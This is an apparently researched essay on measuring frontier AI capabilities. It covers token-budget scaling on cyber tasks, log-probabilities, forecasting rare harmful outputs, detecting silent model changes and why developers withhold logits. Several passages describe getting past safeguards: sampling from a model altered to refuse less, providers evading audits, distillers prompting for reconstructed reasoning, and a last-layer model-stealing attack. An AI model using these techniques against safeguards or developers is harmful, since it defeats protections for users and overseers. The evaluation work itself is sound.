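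The software around the model can affect the result as much as the reasoning effort level. OpenAI reports that keeping reasoning between steps and using compaction roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score at max effort. An evaluator who could select max effort but not those features would have measured only about a third of that score.

### Success against token budget in cybersecurity

AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether the usual limits on agents were causing evaluations to underestimate cyber capabilities. In its March 2026 *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points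 to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

Later work measured the effect by time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. Progress was also faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, since an earlier AISI post gives the longest task in its narrow cyber suite as 12 hours.

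A fixed token cap affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. One such task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported a zero success rate on it for every model.

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the curves had flattened by the time the tests stopped. They measured how much each model gained over the last doubling of the budget, and treated a curve as flat if that rate was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They combined new tests of six models with AISI's cyber results. The "typical" budgets below are the largest they found in common use.

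| Test | Typical budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain between the two | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | – | 50M | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100M | – | Three of five |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | All six |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | One or two of six |
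| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | A few |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | None |

Most of the cyber curves were still rising, so those scores are lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues describe the extra gain on TerminalBench as small, but it came from only 37% more tokens. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

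Performance can level off as the token budget grows either because the model can't get further or because it has already completed most of the task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while a late version of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. When AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. On easier tasks, a small budget can be enough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget would have added little because the tasks were too easy to show the models' limits.

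### Predicting what a larger budget would show

Long runs are expensive to repeat across many tasks, so evaluators would like to predict their results from shorter runs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, and 100 million tokens would give about 35%.

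This is a reasonable guess for one more doubling, but the line can't hold at every budget. It falls below zero at about 1 million tokens and passes 100% at around 410 billion. The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, each with its own minimum budget. It rises only while larger budgets make more tasks solvable, so it flattens when those tasks run out and may jump if several become solvable at a similar budget. The line is much less useful for a single dangerous task. Ten runs of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens would all have failed to complete it, and a line fitted to zeros would not have predicted success at 30 million. Partial credit for completed steps would have given some warning.

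The time a person would take to do a task is another way to predict the token budget it needs. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with human time, following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. This implies that a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. But AISI also says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, about a thousand times as many. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the relationship is too imprecise to use for deciding when to stop a test.

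Extrapolation also fails if something other than the token budget flattened the curve. A turn limit, a timeout or a transcript too long for the model's context window can produce a plateau that looks like a limit of the model. Extrapolating from a rising curve can overestimate results, because the model may reach a problem it can't solve with any number of tokens. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question. In the meantime, it is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let the model solve new tasks.

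### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which more reasoning makes some models less accurate. In one, the prompt says that the reader has an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without extended reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With snippets of code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, improved with more reasoning on the code version.

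Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. This comparison is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. On logic puzzles, o3's longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones, but selecting a higher effort level had no clear effect. Claude Opus 4 became more accurate on the puzzles when more reasoning was requested. Lower accuracy in the longest answers therefore doesn't show that a lower effort setting would help.

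Longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but the effect seems limited to certain tasks and models. Gema and colleagues had to build special tasks because accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic tests, and in a task about predicting students' grades, adding a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. Training can also remove the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning before training, while the trained version reached 77.1% at about 35 to 40 reasoning tokens. Such short reasoning is weak evidence about agents that work through millions of tokens.

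For a capability test, it is better to try several effort levels than to assume that max is best. Reporting the highest score then creates a smaller problem, because that score tends to overstate the model's performance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% at all six levels, and the evaluator runs 100 separate tasks at each. The best of the six scores will average about 56% by luck alone. Choosing the level on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another removes this error.

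Agents can also reach a good answer during a long run and then make it worse, which McFadyen and colleagues found happened often on HealthBench. Scoring the best submission measures whether the model can produce the answer, but a user who can't judge the submissions would get something closer to the last one.

### What budget could a misuser afford?

In cyber tests, models nearly always find more when given a larger budget, so evaluators need a reason to stop raising it. The usual proposal, found in both the EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's playbook, is to match the resources of a plausible attacker, since a budget larger than that could exaggerate the danger.

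Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, applies a similar test to AISI's results for Mythos Preview. He calculates that, at the prices and reliability of the time, a human expert would have done the simulated attack faster, more reliably and more cheaply. That is a good reason not to call the model a bargain for people who can already hire such an expert, but it matters less for an attacker who doesn't know an expert willing to commit a crime, or who wants to attack hundreds of targets at once.

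The runs are also cheap. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per run. Almost any attacker could afford that, so attackers' budgets don't justify a cap of 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator may still need the cap to limit its own spending, because running hundreds of tasks many times each costs far more than one attack.

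Irregular proposes using the cost per success to measure what an attacker would have to spend, and AISI suggests calculating it at several budgets. In the earlier intrusion example, an attacker who restarts after every 1 million tokens would need up to 50 million tokens per success. Restarting after 5 million would lower that to about 14 million, while restarting after 10 million would take 20 million. The 5-million-token budget uses the fewest tokens per success of the three, but it isn't the right budget for finding the most the model can do, since some tasks may need much longer runs.

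The strongest reply to the affordable-budget argument is that prices fall. Anthropic charged 75% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 for rereading text the model had already processed, and such text makes up most of an agent's tokens. Fable 5.1 at max still cost 20% more per task on the Intelligence Index than Fable 5 at max, because it wrote about 1.7 times as much. But the price of a given level of performance fell, since Fable 5.1 at xhigh scored 65 for $2.72 a task, while Fable 5 at max scored 62 for $3.14.

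If prices halve every year, an attacker who spends the same amount can buy eight times as many tokens after three years. In AISI's example of a model that succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens, three more doublings would raise the success rate by about 16 percentage points if the trend held. How far ahead an evaluator should look depends on whether the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it as prices fall and restrict it if necessary. It can't restrict the model once the weights are public or stolen, so a test meant to support releasing the weights should use the budget an attacker could afford years later.

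## What log-probabilities let an evaluator measure

Log-probabilities measure how likely a model was to give its answers, without changing those answers as extra samples, a different temperature or longer reasoning can. Charnock and colleagues say that log-probabilities allow more accurate estimates of capability than sampling alone. They cite two works for this, including *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), whose method works only when the model answers without reasoning first. That condition excludes much of what frontier models now do, but it affects some uses of log-probabilities far more than others.

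### Less noise from the same questions

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions somebody could have asked. Let x be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. If the model answers each of n questions once, its score varies for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the model may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. The two variances add up:

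$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Var(x) is the variance between questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the variance of a single answer, σ², is x(1 − x), and E[σ²] is its average over the questions. If the right answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can read that token's probability instead of sampling an answer. That probability is x, so the second term disappears.

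Suppose a test has 100 questions and the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6.

| What the evaluator does | Answers drawn | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to each of 100 questions | 100 | 0.050 |
| Two answers to each | 200 | 0.041 |
| Four answers to each | 400 | 0.035 |
| Ten answers to each | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| Reads the right answer's probability on each | None | 0.029 |
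| One answer to each of 300 questions | 300 | 0.029 |

Reading the log-probabilities helps as much as tripling the number of questions. Sampling ten answers per question gives most of that benefit, and one-letter answers cost very little. So on this kind of test, log-probabilities mainly help an evaluator with a tight rate limit.

Log-probabilities help more when the evaluator wants to know whether a new model outperforms an old one. Miller recommends comparing the two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. If both models' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference over 100 questions is 0.065 when each model answers each question once and 0.029 when the evaluator uses the probabilities themselves. Matching that with single answers would take five times as many questions.

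Miller's formula also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the test. In a dangerous capability test, the evaluator may care only about the tasks in the test, in which case differences between those tasks don't add to the standard error. In that case, sampling one answer to each of the 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.041, while reading the probabilities reduces it to zero.

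Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get the same benefit, although doing so makes the model repeat its answers. If every question has two options, a temperature of zero turns each success probability above one half into 1 and each one below it into 0. In the example, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error is still 0.050, and resampling can no longer reduce it. The score can also shift. If the success probabilities were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average would be 67%, but the score at temperature zero would average 75%.

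Log-probabilities don't remove the extra uncertainty in a score that comes from questions resembling each other. Miller reports that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, is three times as large when the calculation accounts for questions that share a passage. A biology test with ten questions on each of ten laboratory procedures could have the same problem.

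### Scoring a text the model did not write

An evaluator can use log-probabilities to measure how likely a model is to write a specific text, however rare, without waiting for the model to produce it. The evaluator sends the prompt followed by the text, as though the model had already written it, and a single pass gives the log-probability of each token. These add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

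The probability calculated from an answer's log-probabilities covers only one exact wording, so it is a lower limit on the chance of any correct answer. A high value means the model is likely to give the answer, but a low value is little evidence that it won't, because even a model that is nearly always right may spread its probability over millions of phrasings.

The evaluator also needs an interface that returns the log-probability of any token they name. Many interfaces return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. If the needed token isn't among the top 20, and the twentieth has a probability of 0.1%, the evaluator learns only that the wording they are testing has a probability of at most 0.1%. The model could also succeed with other wordings, so the evaluator can conclude nothing about its ability.

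### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used scoring to predict whether any of many thousands of prompts would get harmful instructions out of a model, even though a few hundred test prompts had all failed. They call a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

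Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

C and c are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a probability of one in 100 million and the best in 1,000 has one in a million. The values of −log Q are 18.4 and 13.8, so a tenfold increase in prompts cut the value by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the value for the best prompt in 100,000 is 7.8, a probability of about one in 2,400. Someone who tried that prompt a few thousand times would probably succeed, although no test with a realistic number of samples would have shown any success.

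They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts, and they scored one fixed sentence of instructions against each prompt. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some must have missed by much more. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities.

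Jones and colleagues acknowledge that scoring one sentence misses other correct answers. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The forecasting method can therefore work without log-probabilities, but it needs many samples.

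These experiments measure how often a model complies with requests it was trained to refuse, so they test its safeguards rather than its abilities. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do would normally use a version without harmlessness training, which rarely refuses. Rare-output estimates are therefore more useful for assessing claims that a model's safeguards work than claims about its abilities.

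### Sampling from a less cautious model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a prompt, however the answer is worded. To show why this matters, they first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but when each request was sampled 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

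To avoid drawing so many samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it is less likely to refuse, draw answers from this altered version, and then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to answer y, and h is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The evaluator computes both probabilities by adding log-probabilities. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful, while 500 samples from the original would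 probably contain no harmful answers.

Every harmful answer in this example has the same ratio, but real ratios vary widely, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a useful saving but much smaller than the example suggests. The judge's accuracy also matters. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, those errors will far outweigh a true rate of one in 10,000.

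They also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, the most successful rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of what users will get.

Altering the model's internal activity requires access to its weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later methods might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. An evaluator who also has a version of the model without harmlessness training could perhaps sample answers from that version and score them under both. Charnock and colleagues include such versions in AL1 but log-probabilities only in AL2, so an evaluator with AL1 access could sample the answers but not correct for the difference between the two versions.

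Other researchers fix the output and look for rare inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several such methods on very small models. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the output had roughly half the average error of a constant guess, or less. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, this search often finds no trigger and the estimate falls to zero, which would make a model look safer than it is in a safety test.

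Evaluators may be able to estimate the probability of some rare outputs without log-probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and regularly moves the samples to the partial answers that look most likely to lead to the rare event. For a simplified example, suppose 10 of 1,000 answers begin by agreeing to a harmful request. The evaluator continues each of those 10 beginnings 100 times, and 10 of the 1,000 continuations are harmful. The estimated probability is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, from 2,000 partial answers. The method needs an interface that will continue a partly written answer, but it doesn't need a second model.

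### Progress before the first success

A pass/fail score can stay at zero while a model is getting closer to solving a task. The invented figures below are for five successive models on a task with one correct short answer.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Log-probability | Chance of any success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 0.01% |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.1% |
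| C | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 1% |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 10% |
| E | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 63% |

An evaluator who draws 100 samples from each model will probably see no successes until model E, so the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly. The log-probability rises by 2.3 from each model to the next, so an evaluator with access to it gets warning several models earlier. Because log-probability is continuous, it can reflect small improvements that a single pass or fail can't.

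Developers already rely on a continuous metric during training, the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the next token. Researchers can predict how this loss falls as models grow, but particular abilities have been harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) is about this difficulty. A continuous metric doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the score depends on more than the probability of the right answer.

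Suppose a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.5%, with the rest going to tokens that aren't options. A larger model gives the same two options 10% and 20%. The log-probability of the right answer is 2.3 higher for the larger model, but that model gets the question wrong if its most likely option is taken as its answer. Forecasting the score would also require the probabilities of the wrong options, which may not change as smoothly.

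Tasks with many steps can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task has 20 steps and the model completes each with probability 0.8, it finishes the whole task 1% of the time. At 0.9 it finishes 12% of the time, and at 0.95, 36%. Partial credit for completed steps, which AISI gives on The Last Ones, shows this progress before the first full success, as log-probabilities do. Unlike the log-probability of a reference solution, it counts progress along any route to the goal.

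### Checking that the model is the one agreed

An evaluation is useful only if it applies to the model that the developer releases. Charnock and colleagues warn that changes in the last weeks before release may make the public model substantially different from the one evaluators tested. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to check for such changes with few resources.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so they repeat the request, average each token's log-probability, and compare the averages from two dates. To test whether chance could explain a difference, they shuffle the requests between the dates many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as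 much. An evaluator could make the same recording on the last day of testing and compare it with one from the public model.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models and could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning on one example. The accuracy figures below are the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

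| What the test compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The log-probability test was the most accurate, though its lead over the algebra questions was small and the margins of error overlap. It cost about a thousandth as much as the cheaper text-only test. Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 public endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. Two providers declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

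A text-only method has since removed most of the cost advantage. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature near zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the model makes it strongly favor one of them. With five such prompts and three samples of each, they reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. They tested a different set of altered models, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the table, but at these prices cost is not a reason to choose one method over the other.

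This method found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. Over 23 days of tracking 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion. But the method needs a temperature near zero, which several developers no longer allow on their reasoning models. It also failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning, because it couldn't read the first token the model produced.

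Both methods work best when nobody is trying to evade them. A developer hiding a change could recognise a one-letter prompt and send it to the old model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of evasion, along with providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at distinguishing four models from their compressed versions. Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees where they are available, though a provider could store or recreate the expected values for prompts it recognises.

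More recent methods do not need log-probabilities from the provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an auditor who runs their own copy of the model on the returned texts and calculates how likely that copy was to have written them, which for a closed model requires access to the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a check that uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning, which developers show more readily than the reasoning itself.

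An evaluator who detects a change in log-probabilities also can't tell from it whether the model has become more dangerous. The cause may be new hardware, a new system prompt or training that taught the model to write exploits. The evaluator learns only that the test results may no longer apply, which is a reason to ask the developer what changed and perhaps to repeat part of the test.

### When the model reasons first

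With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. The overall chance of answer a to prompt x is an average over every chain of reasoning r that the model might produce:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Evaluators can't compute this sum because there are far too many possible chains. An evaluator who reads the probability of the final answer gets P(a | x, r) for only the one chain the model produced, and that chain has usually settled the answer already. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 98% after 60% of chains and 2% after the other 40%. Reading the final probability then removes only about 8% of the variance within the question, while drawing a second complete answer halves it.

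Log-probabilities therefore do little to reduce variance in evaluations of reasoning models. They still reduce it when reasoning is switched off, but the model is then probably weaker, so even a precise score would be the wrong measurement for a capability test. Testing without reasoning could still be useful for quickly checking what a model has memorised, for example with multiple-choice questions about virology.

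Scoring a fixed answer has the same difficulty, and the evaluator also has to supply the reasoning. If the developer hides the model's reasoning, the evaluator can't collect examples of it to score. An evaluator who writes the reasoning instead is measuring how the model continues someone else's thinking.

Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends importance sampling to reasoning models by scoring the reasoning and the answer together, but they tested only models that don't reason. Long reasoning is likely to be a serious obstacle because the ratio p/q is multiplied across tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 500 answers of 200 tokens carry as much information as about 300 equally weighted ones. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, one or two answers would dominate the estimate.

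One of their refinements might help: the altered model writes only the opening tokens and the original model writes the rest, so the ratio stops growing after the switch. This works if the opening largely determines the outcome, as it may when a model decides whether to refuse. It is less promising for a hard problem where the decisive step comes thousands of tokens later. The method of Liu and colleagues may adapt better because it can restart from promising intermediate points, but a developer would have to let the evaluator continue a half-finished chain of reasoning.

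Long agentic tasks have no single answer token whose log-probability an evaluator could use. An agent may write 100,000 tokens over 100 steps, and what it writes depends on how the computers it is attacking respond. At an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, the transcript's total would be −10,000. That total is not a useful measure of the agent's chance of success, because many other transcripts would also succeed. The evaluator has to run the agent repeatedly to measure that chance. Partial credit is a better continuous metric for these tasks, and it works through any interface that lets the agent run.

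Change detection remains the most workable use of log-probabilities because it needs only one token and doesn't depend on the model being right. The evaluator can switch reasoning off for the check, because retraining usually affects all of a model's weights and so should alter even its reply to a one-letter prompt. With reasoning off, the check would miss a change that affects only the reasoning mode, such as a lower limit on reasoning length. The check also needs an interface that returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach in 2025 did so, each for between 5 and 20 tokens. That is enough for this test, but customers of GPT-6 Astra can't run it.

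## Why developers withhold log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are useful to a developer's rivals as well as to its evaluators. A rival can use them for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or extraction (working out part of a model's design from its outputs). Extraction is the better documented reason for withholding them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to an extraction attack, and researchers from both companies were among its authors. The claim that developers withhold log-probabilities to prevent distillation is mostly an inference by outsiders.

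### What a student model learns from probabilities

In distillation, a "student" model learns to predict what a "teacher" model would write. If the student sees only the teacher's text, each training step compares the student's probabilities q with the single token y that the teacher produced. If it also sees the teacher's probabilities p, the step compares two whole distributions. Training tries to minimise one of these losses:

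$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log q_y \qquad\qquad L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Averaged over the teacher's random draws, the first loss equals the second, so both push the student towards the same result. Text just gets there with more noise. Each training step changes the student's logits in proportion to the target minus q. Suppose there are three possible tokens and the student so far considers them equally likely:

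| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Student's probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Change when the student sees all the probabilities | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Change when it sees only that the teacher wrote A | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Change when it sees only that the teacher wrote C | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

When the teacher writes A, the text-only step pushes B down ten times as hard as it should. One time in ten the teacher writes C, and the step then pushes both A and C in the wrong direction. These errors cancel out only over many examples. Estimating C's 10% probability from text, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take about 900 samples of the next token from the same starting text, whereas a single request for log-probabilities returns the value.

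The overall gain for distillation is less than 900-fold, because a student learns from similar passages as well as identical ones, and because the text alone conveys almost as much as the log-probabilities where the teacher is nearly certain. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the variance of the text-only step is about 270 times smaller than in the example. Log-probabilities therefore add most where several continuations are plausible, such as when choosing an approach to a problem, and little in the middle of a familiar line of code. Without them, a distiller can reduce the same noise by collecting more text.

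Showing only the most likely tokens gives a developer little protection, because those tokens hold most of the probability. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, mention distillation as one use of a model's full output. They guess that most interfaces return only part of it because the whole is large and expensive to send, and "perhaps also to prevent API abuse".

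### Distillation from text alone

The largest distillation campaigns that developers have described worked without log-probabilities, as far as the public accounts show. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces a reward signal for reinforcement learning. All of this requires only text output, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention logits or log-probabilities.

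OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee in February 2026. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, in The News, quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain "outputs for distillation" and reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes the memo on "new, obfuscated methods" for evading OpenAI's defences. None of these quotations mentions log-probabilities. Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

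These are companies' accounts of their rivals, and Anthropic uses its account to argue for export controls on chips. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the memo. But if Anthropic is right about who was behind the traffic, three developers thought text alone was worth a very large effort. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

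A developer could reply that distillers use text only because they can't get log-probabilities, which would have let them learn the same things from fewer exchanges. That is probably true, and fewer exchanges would also be harder to detect. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by its volume and repetition, since a single prompt may look innocent. So withholding log-probabilities makes distillation more expensive and easier to detect, but doesn't prevent it.

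Hiding the model's reasoning also protects against distillation, and is probably a stronger defence than withholding log-probabilities. Reasoning made up 86% of the output in the example from OpenAI's customer guide, so hiding it removes most of the text that a student model could learn from, including the steps that led to the answer. It also makes the answer's log-probabilities less useful to a distiller, because the reasoning has often determined a short answer before the model writes it.

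Distillers have tried to get around this defence too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The resulting text may not match the model's original reasoning, but it can still serve as training data. Anthropic has since built tools to detect such prompts.

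### How logits reveal a model's width

Just before a language model produces its logits, it has condensed everything it computed about the text into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. Engineers call d the model's hidden dimension, or width. The final layer multiplies the hidden state s by a table of weights W to get one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W s$$

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden width, so the logits can't vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens, a width of 1 and weights of 2, 1 and −3, the hidden state is a single number, s. If s is 1, the logits are (2, 1, −3), and if s is 2, they are (4, 2, −6). The logits are a multiple of (2, 1, −3) for every prompt, so anyone who collects a few sets of logits can see that only one number is changing.

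The same thing happens in a real model with more dimensions. Once an observer has as many independent sets of logits as the model's width, every further set is a weighted sum of those. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the 4,097th set is the first that the observer could have built from the others, which reveals the width. Log-probabilities are almost as revealing, because they are the logits shifted by the same amount for every token. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the same kind of limit applies to log-probabilities.

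With enough outputs, an attacker can also recover W, but only up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix G, because the weights WG and the hidden state G⁻¹s produce exactly the same logits as W and s. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement from an appendix to the original attack paper. Models normalise the hidden state before the final layer, which places it on a sphere, and this limits G to rotations and reflections.

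Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

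OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and, for less than $1,000, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

OpenAI tries to keep details like width secret. Its technical report on GPT-4 cites competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size or architecture, and width gives a rough idea of total size. A competitor could learn something from the width but would still be far from having the model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the final layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

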